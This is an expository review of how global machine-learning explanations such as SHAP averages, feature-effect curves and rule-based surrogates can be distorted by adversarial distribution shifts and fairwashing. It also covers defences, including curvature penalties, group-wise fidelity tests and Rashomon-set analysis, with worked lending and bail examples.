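# Defending global explanations of machine-learning models against adversarially chosen distribution shifts

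## What a global explanation is and what can be attacked

A global explanation summarizes how a machine-learning model behaves over a whole population of inputs. It may be a short list of rules, a ranking of the input features or a curve of average effects. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, usually by giving each input feature a score. Both exist because the most accurate models tend to be too complicated to read, so people treat them as black boxes, known only by their inputs and outputs. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, local explanations help someone who reviews every decision, while global ones help to vet a model before it starts deciding without a human. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, note that opacity can hold back the use of such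 models in banking and insurance.

A global explanation depends on data as well as on the model. An analyst computes it over a dataset, called the reference data, and a different dataset can yield a different summary of the same model. Data can shift for ordinary reasons, as when a lender opens branches in a poorer region. In an adversarially chosen distribution shift, a person chooses the change in the data to distort an explanation or to make a previously accurate one false. A defence is meant to limit what that person can achieve.

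### Model, data and method

Suppose a lender scores applications with a model f, which takes an applicant's features x and returns a probability of approval. If p is the distribution of applicants and g is the explanation method, the explanation is g(f, p), and it can change when g, f or p changes. This notation is simplified from *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024). Nobody observes p itself, so the analyst uses a finite file of applicants in its place in every calculation.

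One choice of g is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box so that people can read the imitation instead. For the lender it might be a rule set: refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns under 30,000, and approve everyone else. It might also be a linear model in which each missed payment takes a fixed number of points off the score. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, write the usual recipe as a minimisation. From a family of readable models, choose the model E with the smallest average error

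𝔼ₚ[ℓ(E(x), f(x))],

where ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch between the two outputs. Fidelity is one minus this error. If a mismatch costs 1 and a match costs 0, fidelity is the share of inputs on which E and f give the same output. For numerical predictions Herbinger and colleagues use R² instead, the share of the variation in f's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. The small p in the formula does a lot of work: a mismatch on applicants who are rare under p costs next to nothing.

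Global feature importance summarizes the model with one number per feature. Permutation importance shuffles a column of the data and measures how much accuracy falls. The lender might learn that shuffling incomes lowers accuracy by six percentage points and shuffling postcodes lowers it by one. Another method averages the sizes of many local scores, such as the SHAP scores described below, and might show that income moves the approval probability by 0.12 on average.

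These methods can disagree even on data that no adversary has chosen. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, consider two perfectly correlated features that both predict the outcome well. Retraining the model without one of them does not reduce accuracy, so each appears unimportant by that test. Their own method, SAGE, assigns the two equal importance, and it can assign importance to a feature that f never uses.

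Feature-effect curves show how the average prediction changes with one feature. To compute partial dependence, the lender sets every applicant's income to 20,000, averages the predictions, then repeats this at 30,000 and so on. The average predicted approval might rise from 0.35 to 0.70 as income increases. To compute accumulated local effects, the lender changes income in small steps, averages the change in prediction at each step among applicants who earn about that much, and adds up the changes.

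Baniecki and colleagues use a toy example to show how much of such a curve can come from the data. Their model returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence of the first feature, at any positive value, equals the probability that the second feature is positive. If the second feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the curve is flat at 0.5, as if the first feature had no effect. If it is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the curve steps up from 0.25 to 0.75, and between −3 and 1, it steps down by the same amount. The model and the distribution of the first feature are the same in all three cases.

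A circuit is a set of a neural network's internal units, with the connections among them, that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. In the lender's network, it might be a few units that detect missed payments and push the output towards refusal. Finding a circuit requires access to the model's internals, which the other methods don't need. The choice of data still matters, because researchers find circuits by running the network on chosen inputs and observing what happens when they disable or alter its parts.

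### Shapley values

Much of the work on importance scores rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the winnings rise when a given player arrives. The player's Shapley value is the average of those rises. With two players and winnings v, this comes to

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

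SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, treats the features as players in a game and the model's output as the winnings. A trained model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces an absent feature with its value in a baseline case (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022, *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*).

Suppose a model gives an applicant with a high income and no missed payments an approval probability of 0.90, and gives a baseline applicant with a low income and a missed payment 0.20. Raising only the baseline's income gives 0.40, and clearing only the payment record gives 0.50. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it is changed first (0.40 − 0.20) and 0.40 if it is changed second (0.90 − 0.50), so its Shapley score is the average, 0.30. The payment record adds 0.30 if changed first and 0.50 if changed second, so its score is 0.40. Shapley scores always sum to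 the difference between the applicant's probability and the baseline's, which here is 0.70.

Now keep the model and the applicant, and change only the baseline:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline's probability | Score for income | Score for payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payment | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| High income, missed payment | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

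In practice SHAP averages over many baselines from the reference data, so income can score anything from 0 to 0.40 here, depending on the mix of baselines. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same effect on a toy dataset with two population groups in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They explained one point twice, first with its own group as reference data and then with both groups. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to the other.

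Averaging local scores again gives a global explanation. Laberge and colleagues average them over both the cases to explain and the baselines, so the result depends on both sets of data. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, give a common variant that sums the absolute values of the scores so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in prediction error that each group of features brings, so it also requires the true outcomes.

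### Who can change what

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explanation itself, which are p, f and g in the notation above. Different people control each of these.

The most obvious attacker is the company under audit. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, has little reason to provide an explanation that would help the customer contest the refusal. Bordt and colleagues list what such a provider can choose: the explanation algorithm, its settings, the shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. Models with different boundaries can get different explanations even when they make mostly the same predictions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently, even at a point where both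 gave the same answer. Bordt and colleagues discuss local explanations, but the company has the same choices when it prepares a global one. It can also manipulate the explanation without changing the model, by choosing which data the auditor sees. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company keeps its data private and agrees to send the auditor only a subset, which it picks itself.

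A data supplier, such as a credit bureau, can influence p without controlling the model. By adding, dropping or editing records, it can change the data that someone else uses to compute an explanation honestly. If the lender also trains on those records, f changes too. Baniecki and colleagues treat these two cases separately, and a guarantee for a fixed f does not automatically apply to a model retrained on the altered data.

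Another possible attacker is whoever produces the explanation, perhaps a consultant or software vendor, who controls g. Lakkaraju and Bastani study this attacker, who changes neither the model nor the data but chooses, among rule sets with high fidelity, one that leaves out the features a reader would object to. A lender that explains its own model to its regulator may fill all of these roles. Anyone who can swap the model or the method has little need to tamper with the data, so a defence against shifts in p is most useful when someone independent has fixed f and g.

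Distributions can shift without an attacker. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) deals with mild drift from seasons, demographic change or faulty sensors. A defence that holds for every shift up to a given size also covers drift within that limit.

### Robust fidelity and output stability

"Withstanding a shift" can mean two things, both defined in terms of a shift set. The shift set is the set of changes to the data that a defence should withstand.

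Robust fidelity means that a fixed explanation E, computed once on p, still matches f on every distribution p′ in the shift set. A regulator who files a rule set and consults it for three years needs this property. Output stability means that running the method g again on p′ gives an explanation g(f, p′) close to the original g(f, p). This property matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the company could have obtained a different summary by sending a different sample.

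Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the loss of fidelity with two perfectly correlated features. In lending terms, suppose that high earners always have low debts and low earners always have high debts. If the model approves applicants based only on low debt and the surrogate approves them based only on high income, the surrogate has 100% fidelity. If income and debt then become independent, and each is high half the time, the surrogate matches the model on only half the applicants, even though neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

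An explanation method can be perfectly stable without being accurate. One that returns "approve everyone" for every model and dataset never changes its output, but its fidelity is 60% when the lender approves 60% of applicants and only 10% in a group where the lender approves 10%. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, show that the local explanation least sensitive to changes in its input is a constant one, which they call vacuous. Any score that measures only stability has this flaw. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* defines such a score from the distance between the average explanations before and after a shift, with 1 for no change, so a constant explanation would score 1.

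An explanation can also change while its fidelity stays the same. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or a low income. Two decision trees can represent this rule, one checking payments first and the other checking income first. Both reproduce the lender's decision for every possible applicant, so no shift can lower their fidelity. But a standard tree-building algorithm starts with the feature that best separates refusals from approvals in the reference data. Someone who controls that data can therefore decide which feature sits at the top, where readers tend to look for the main reason. Robustness to shifts thus doesn't guarantee stability, although Lakkaraju and colleagues reasonably expect robust explanations to be more stable.

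*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) measured a milder form of this on simulated data. Its five-layer trees agreed with the random forests they approximated on about 95% of labels. When 100 trees were fitted to one fixed forest, each on freshly generated inputs, they all had the same structure only if the algorithm could draw up to a million inputs per split. With smaller limits the structures varied, although agreement with the forest was hardly any worse. On real answers from 836 people to an 88-question depression survey, with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, 86 of 100 trees shared a structure. Because p was held constant, all of this variation came from chance. An attacker who can choose the sample can at least pick the most convenient of the structures that chance produces.

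*$\phi$-Table* (2025) finds the same separation between stability and fidelity in tables of surrogate coefficients. On datasets of airfoil noise and concrete strength, the coefficients barely moved under resampling although fidelity was only moderate. Fidelity was also moderate on California house prices, but the coefficients were the least stable of all.

Fidelity can be measured as the share of outputs that match the model's only when the explanation predicts outputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that for feature scores, definitions of fidelity vary more and mostly measure how the output changes when someone perturbs the features the explanation marks as important. A partial-dependence curve, which shows average effects, is correct by definition for the data behind it, apart from estimation error, but it misleads readers who take it to describe applicants from another distribution.

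Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient-based explanations of handwritten-digit predictions over small random changes to the image. Sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23, and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. They measured infidelity as the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that occurs. However, they smoothed local explanations, and only moderately. With enough smoothing, the explanation becomes constant.

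Defences generally target either robust fidelity or output stability. Fitting a surrogate to the worst shift in a set targets fidelity. Bounds on how far a feature-effect curve can move, and certificates from votes over random subsamples, target stability. These bounds and certificates hold even if the summary was wrong from the start.

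## Why global explanations are harder to defend than local ones

Most defences protect local explanations. In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek tabulated 21 works on defending explanations, and only two cover a global method. About half of the 21 address the same attack, which is easy to define: someone changes one input slightly, so that the model's output stays about the same but the explanation changes a great deal. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) demonstrated this attack on neural networks that classify images, and traced the vulnerability to the curvature of the networks' output.

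### Limiting curvature

A common local explanation for a neural network is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input feature increases. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. Where curvature is high, a tiny change to the input can greatly change the gradient while leaving the output the same.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a limit. Let h(x) be the gradient at the original input and h(x′) the gradient after the nudge. The second derivatives of the output form a matrix called the Hessian. If H* is the largest size that this matrix reaches at any input, then

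‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ H* · L,

where L is the length of a path from x to x′. A car that never accelerates by more than 2 metres per second each second cannot gain more than 10 metres per second in five seconds, and the same reasoning applies here. Each small step along the path changes the gradient by at most H* times the length of the step, and the steps add up. If H* is 0.5, a nudge of length 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 0.05. If H* is 50, the limit is 5.

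A change of 0.05 is small relative to a gradient of size 5 but large relative to one of size 0.05. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the curvature by the size of the gradient, which gives a similar limit on the relative change.

The defence is to train the network so that its curvature stays low. Dombrowski and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

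loss = L₀ + ζ Σₓ ‖H(x)‖².

L₀ is the usual loss, the sum runs over the training inputs, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass through the network for every pixel, so the method estimates the Hessian's size from random directions. It also replaces the common ReLU activation function, which has a kink, with a smooth version called Softplus. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero or undefined, so the penalty would have nothing to reduce.

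They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding random noise to each test image and correlating the explanations from before and after the noise was added. At the highest noise level in their main tests, the correlation was 0.34 for a Softplus network without the penalty and 0.73 with a moderate penalty. Accuracy stayed at about 86%. A much stronger penalty raised the correlation to 0.94 but lowered accuracy to 80%.

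Random noise is a weaker test than an attack, because an attacker would search for the most damaging small change to the input. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) searched for changes that would disrupt the ranking of features and measured what share of the top features stayed at the top. The curvature penalty raised that share from 59% to 85% on handwritten digits and from 67% to 77% on CIFAR-10. On three tabular datasets it lowered the share slightly, for example from 83% to 78% on data about bank customers. They attribute this to the gaps between scores, which also affect the ranking. If two features score 0.30 and 0.29, a change of 0.02 in one of them can swap their places, and even a model with low curvature may allow a change that large. On the bank data, a version of their training that only widened the gaps kept all of the top eight features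 at the top.

Training with the penalty also takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026). The paper obtained more robust gradients with almost no extra computation by raising the learning rate, but the gain often failed to carry over to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. Neither approach guarantees anything about a particular image, whereas *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees that no change to the image within a stated distance can alter the certified map of important pixels.

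The local problem is not fully solved. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and they propose a new definition of similar inputs. But the defender of a local explanation knows which input it concerns and only has to consider inputs close to it.

### The same rows in different proportions

Suppose the lender reports a global importance for missed payments, computed as the average size of that feature's local scores. The size is 0.6 for the 20% of applicants who have missed a payment and 0.05 for everyone else, so the average is

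0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16.

Now someone who controls the file cuts the share of applicants with a missed payment to 10%:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105.

The reported importance has fallen by about a third, although the model is the same and every applicant in the new file also appeared in the old one. The local scores are also unchanged, provided the lender keeps the same baselines. By choosing other proportions, the attacker could obtain any average between 0.05 and 0.6.

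A local defence partly protects the average. If no permitted nudge can change any applicant's score by more than 0.01, nudging every applicant at once cannot move the average by more than 0.01. But reweighting exploits existing differences between applicants without nudging anyone, and a stable explanation preserves those differences.

Low curvature restricts how much the gradients of two applicants can differ, but the limit grows with the distance between them. With H* at 0.5, the limit is 0.05 for a nudge of length 0.1 and 5 for two applicants who are 10 units apart. Real applicants are usually much further apart than an original input and its nudged copy. For scores that measure contributions relative to a baseline, the average can change even when curvature is zero. If a linear model subtracts 0.1 for each missed payment and the baseline applicant has none, an applicant with one missed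 payment gets a score of size 0.1, and one with four gets 0.4. The gradient is identical everywhere, but the average score depends on how many applicants of each kind the file contains.

Laberge and colleagues used this weakness to attack global Shapley values, which average over many baselines. They did not change the model or the rows. Instead, they searched for weights on the baselines that would shrink the score of a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, while keeping the distribution close to the original. The median reduction was about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on two others.

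### Measuring a shift

A defender who cannot rule out reweighting altogether might try to withstand all small shifts, but must first decide what counts as small. One common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Another is Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which depends on how far apart the rows are. The same shift can be very small by one measure and very large by the other.

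Suppose that applicants with a missed payment all earn 20,000 and have an approval probability of 0.2, while the rest all earn 60,000 and have an approval probability of 0.8. Compare the reweighting above with a trivial edit that adds 1 to every income:

| | Missed-payment group cut from 20% to 10% | 1 added to every income |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 1 (the maximum) |
| Wasserstein distance in income | 4,000 | 1 |
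| Wasserstein distance in approval probability | 0.06 | Close to 0 |
| Average score for missed payments | Falls from 0.16 to 0.105 | Hardly changes |

The trivial edit is ten times as large as the reweighting when measured by total variation, because no income in the new file matches any in the old one. But the reweighting is 4,000 times as large as the edit when measured by Wasserstein distance in income. Laberge and colleagues measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance between model outputs, which can also miss large changes. If the two groups had the same approval probability, that distance would be zero for any reweighting, even one that removed a group entirely.

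The same choice arises in distributionally robust optimization, which looks for decisions that work well under every distribution in a chosen set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists three ways to describe such a set: by moments such as means and variances, by divergences, or by how much probability must be moved and how far. It also treats the set's size as critical.

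For sets based on Wasserstein distance, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to choose the size. A statistician can calculate how far a random sample is likely to be from the population, test different sizes on held-out data, or decide how much caution to accept in exchange for robustness. The sampling calculation is the most principled, but it measures only chance variation, not how far a dishonest data supplier would shift the distribution.

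### Rankings, rules and unknown shifts

Many global explanations are also discrete, so gradients are of limited use to the defender. Suppose income has an average importance score of 0.13 both among applicants who have missed a payment and among those who haven't, so reweighting the two groups doesn't change it. The importance of missed payments is 0.05 + 0.55w, where w is the share of applicants who have missed one. Missed payments rank first as w falls from 20% to 15%, but income ranks first at 14%. The ranking changes at about w = 14.5%. It is constant on either side of that point, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the point itself, where the gradient doesn't exist.

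Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with local rankings. They optimized the gap between two scores, which changes smoothly, instead of the order of the features. A similar approach could work for a global ranking. Rule sets have no obvious smooth substitute, because a rule is either in the list or not. A small change in the data may change which of two lists is chosen when both match the model about equally well.

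Reducing a network's curvature also requires training it, which an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do. A company that wants a misleading summary has no reason to do it for the auditor. Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Their gradients are zero almost everywhere, so a gradient penalty would have no effect.

The defender also has to guess which shift will come. The HELOC dataset, a set of credit records used in experiments by Baniecki and colleagues, has 9,871 rows and 23 features. An attacker who changes one row chooses 23 numbers, while one who reweights the whole dataset chooses 9,871 weights that add up to one. A lender might prepare for more applicants from poorer regions, but the attacker might instead remove older applicants with missed payments. Preparing for every possible reweighting doesn't help either, because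 in the example above the defender could guarantee only that the average lies between 0.05 and 0.6.

### What averaging protects

Averaging helps the defender against an attacker who can alter only a few rows. In a file of 1,000 applicants, reducing one applicant's score from 0.6 to 0 lowers the average by 0.0006. The attacker would have to delete about 111 of the 200 applicants who have missed a payment, or swap 100 of them for applicants who haven't, to lower the importance of missed payments from 0.16 to 0.105. A local explanation lacks this protection because the attacker needs to alter only the row it explains. A discrete summary, such as a ranking of features, benefits less from averaging because a single row can decide which of two nearly tied features comes first.

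A large sample also makes it hard to get a convenient result by luck. Suppose 20% of applicants in a large population have missed a payment, and an attacker can only draw random samples and pick the one with the lowest share of missed payments. With samples of 200 applicants, about one in 10,000 would have a share of 10.5% or less, and a computer can find one quickly. With samples of 1,000, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ would, which is too rare to find in practice. When Laberge and colleagues gave repeated sampling the same computing time as their search for weights, it reduced the sensitive feature's score by less than the search did.

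Large manipulations can also be detectable. An auditor who knows from another source that a fifth of applicants have missed a payment should notice if only a tenth of those in the file have. Laberge and colleagues found that their statistical checks consistently detected an older attack, which edits rows and can produce unrealistic people, but missed their own reweighted samples.

Local scores can also help to expose an attack. Baniecki and Biecek point out that an attack on a global explanation may disturb local ones too, which could make it easier to detect. Reweighting leaves the local scores unchanged, but they can still show how the model treats individual applicants. In the lender's altered file, the remaining applicants with a missed payment still have scores of size 0.6, so anyone who looks at them individually will see how heavily the model relies on missed payments in their cases,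 regardless of the average.

Some explanations are also hard to distort in practice. Baniecki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for edits to the data that would change feature-effect curves as much as possible. The algorithm often changed the curves drastically on a small diabetes dataset, but had much less success on a synthetic one, even though its prediction task was simple.

Global explanations are harder to defend than local ones against someone who controls the proportions of the reference data, especially if the explanation is a ranking or a set of rules. They are easier to defend against someone who can tamper with only a few rows of a large file. An independent auditor may also be able to collect a fresh sample and recompute the global explanation. A refused applicant can't do this, because a local explanation has to be about that applicant's own data.

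## Rule summaries that match the model's outputs and still mislead

Even if an independent auditor collects a fresh sample, a rule summary can match the model on nearly every applicant in it and still give the wrong reasons for the decisions, because fidelity measures only whether the summary's outputs agree with the model's. Yet analysts commonly read the summary instead of the model when fidelity is high. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states that a surrogate similar enough to the black box "can be interpreted in its place".

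### Two features that always move together

A surrogate can reach 100% fidelity while using the wrong feature, as the lending example with income and debt showed. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the same point with a feature x₁ that follows a standard normal distribution and a second feature x₂ that always equals x₁. The black box returns 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and the summary returns 1 if x₁ is at least 0. If a lender may use x₁ but not x₂, the summary hides the black box's use of the forbidden feature without making any errors.

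More data from the same population would not help. A fitting algorithm works from a table of inputs and outputs, and a model that tests x₁ would produce the same table as one that tests x₂. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that models which predict alike through different mechanisms should get different explanations, but no method that uses only this table can meet that standard.

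In the lending example, fidelity fell to half when the features became independent, but a much smaller change also lowers it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ stay normally distributed but their correlation falls to ρ. They then have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and this probability is the summary's fidelity:

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Fidelity of the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
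| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0% |

The summary's agreement with the model drops most with the first small loss of correlation. One remedy is to fit the summary to the worst case among many shifted populations, because only a rule about x₂ matches the model in all of them.

An auditor who can query the model could also show that the summary differs from it with one invented input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for which the black box returns 0 and the summary returns 1. However, nobody in the data has such values, and a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs raises its own problems. Functional equivalence is a stricter standard than fidelity because it requires the same output on every possible input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a computer can check this quickly for two decision trees by comparing their leaves,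 but the difficulty depends strongly on the kinds of model involved. An auditor who sees only a neural network's outputs generally cannot establish equivalence with any finite number of queries.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Call a model acceptable if it avoids the features that readers object to and includes the ones they expect. Let L be the error of the best unrestricted summary, and let ε_R be the error of the best acceptable model, however complicated, when it imitates the black box. Let ε_A be the extra error from requiring that a readable summary of that acceptable model is acceptable too. Then some acceptable summary has an error of at most

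L + 2ε_R + ε_A.

With errors of 2%, 3% and 1%, the total is 9%, so a summary with at least 91% fidelity exists that never mentions the forbidden features. It reconstructs them from other features, much as a postcode can stand in for race.

### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such summaries mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The model labeled a defendant as risky or not risky from 37 features. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 reported some familiarity.

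They first asked the students which features a model should and should not use. The students considered race and gender the most objectionable features, and previous jail terms and missed court dates the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that deserved distrust by these standards, because it used race and gender and ignored the two relevant features. The model was itself a readable rule set, so the researchers could also show it to people directly and measure how much people trusted it when they knew how it worked.

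To write the summaries, they adapted an algorithm that searches for short rule sets with high fidelity. They deleted every candidate condition that mentioned an unwanted feature and added a reward for including each wanted feature. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three summaries, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

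| What the student saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Summary with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Summary with only the wanted two | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The summaries had nearly the same fidelity, but the students' trust in them depended heavily on whether they mentioned race and gender. The students' written reasons confirmed this. A warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, did not prevent the effect.

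The four groups averaged about ten people. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could come from one or two students. The researchers also knew what this audience wanted to see because they had asked. A real company would have to guess, although it could easily predict that people would object to the use of race and gender.

The other six students used an interactive version of the tool. They could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get back rules grouped by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the approach works only if the company cannot rig the tool.

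### Choosing a summary that looks fairer

A company may want to hide unequal outcomes as well as an embarrassing feature. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions, and the company has to explain those decisions with a single rule list. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, such as the approval rates of men and women. Their algorithm looks for rule lists with a low value of

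(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK,

where error is one minus fidelity, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count. After finding the best list, the algorithm removes one of that list's conditions from the menu and searches again, which produces many different lists. The researchers generated 50 lists under each of 12 settings. From those with at most half the model's unfairness, they took the one with the highest fidelity.

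On US census data, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13 in the model and 0.058 in the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. On criminal records from Florida, where the model predicts reoffending, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%. An alert auditor would reject a list that contradicts the model in a quarter of cases. The census result is more worrying because the list matches the model more closely. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census model and the least important in the chosen list.

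Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four datasets with several kinds of model, summary and fairness measure. Logistic-regression summaries with less than half the model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on the Florida records. The credit-card figure is less impressive than it looks, because those models had unfairness gaps of only 1 to 4 percentage points. Fidelity fell the most on the Florida records, where the models had gaps of 14 to 31 points.

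Aïvodji and colleagues concluded in 2021 that most manipulated summaries would escape detection if an auditor tested them on people outside the group of complainants they were tailored to. In their experiments that year, the summaries reached similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on people whom the company had never seen, although their smaller experiments in 2019 had found slightly lower fidelity outside the group. The summaries also carried over to other models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of the census cases matched three other models, trained for the same task, on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore keep using a flattering summary after it updates its model.

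However, the complainants and the unseen people were random draws from the same dataset. The experiments show that these summaries generalize to new people from that dataset, but they did not test populations in which the features are correlated differently.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

Overall fidelity is a poor way to detect fairwashing because a summary can shrink the gap between groups by changing few decisions, especially if one group is small. Suppose a lender's model decides on 800 men and 200 women. An honest summary gets 5% of the model's approvals and 5% of its refusals wrong in both groups. A manipulated summary has the same error rates for men but approves 20% of the women the model refuses.

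| | Lender's model | Honest summary | Manipulated summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 480 (60%) | 472 (59%) | 472 (59%) |
| Women approved | 80 (40%) | 82 (41%) | 100 (50%) |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 18 points | 9 points |
| Fidelity overall | | 95% | 93.2% |
| Fidelity among men | | 95% | 95% |
| Fidelity among women | | 95% | 86% |

The manipulated summary halves the honest one's gap and loses less than two points of overall fidelity. Among women it loses nine.

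*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this difference into a test. For each group, the auditor calculates how often the summary approves and refuses the people the model approved, and how often it approves and refuses the people the model refused, which gives four rates per group. The auditor compares the two sets of rates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up r · ln(r/s) over the four pairs of rates r and s. The divergence is 0 for the honest summary in the table and about 0.09 for the manipulated one. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the summary as fairwashed. The auditor needs only the complainants' records, the decisions they received and the ability to query the summary.

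When decision trees imitated a random forest on the Florida records, halving the trees' unfairness quadrupled the divergence. The divergence was a weaker signal on the bank-marketing data, where it hardly differed between mild and heavy fairwashing.

The honest summary in the table also understates the model's unfairness, by two points, and Shamsabadi and colleagues show why. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the summary also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the summary approves. If both rates are the same in each group, then

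summary's gap = model's gap × (T − F).

In the example, this is 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18. Ordinary errors make approved and refused people look more alike, and so make the groups look more alike. A summary can reproduce the full gap only if it has perfect fidelity or its errors happen to differ between groups in the right way. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing while the model itself is unfair. An auditor cannot treat every understated gap as fraud and so has to tolerate some divergence, and a dishonest company can exploit whatever divergence the threshold allows.

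Shamsabadi and colleagues used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence, to measure how much fairwashing was still possible under the detection threshold. The attacker searched for the fairest-looking logistic regression that kept high fidelity and stayed under the threshold. The model under attack had a gap of 0.214 on the Florida records. With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker found a summary with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap was 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues count this as robustness, but the attack still halved the gap, which was enough to count as success in the earlier fairwashing experiments. A threshold of 0.1 would also raise many false alarms, since summaries of this model with only slight fairwashing already had an average detection score of about 0.1.

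An auditor with these records can also calculate the model's own gap without any summary. The comparison adds evidence about whether the company manipulated the summary on purpose. It does not protect against a lie about which feature the model uses. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the summary agrees with the model on everyone in every group, so the divergence is zero.

### The full set of equally faithful summaries

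Another approach is to ask how much the faithful summaries differ from one another. The models in a family that perform almost as well as the best one form its Rashomon set. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. Two summaries that each contradict the black box on 5% of applicants can contradict each other on as many as 10%, if they err on different applicants.

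If some summaries in the set look fair and others look unfair, a fair-looking summary is little evidence about the model. Aïvodji and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to measure how much room a company has to fairwash. They calculated the lowest and highest unfairness among logistic regressions at each level of fidelity. The range was wider on the census data than on the Florida records, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

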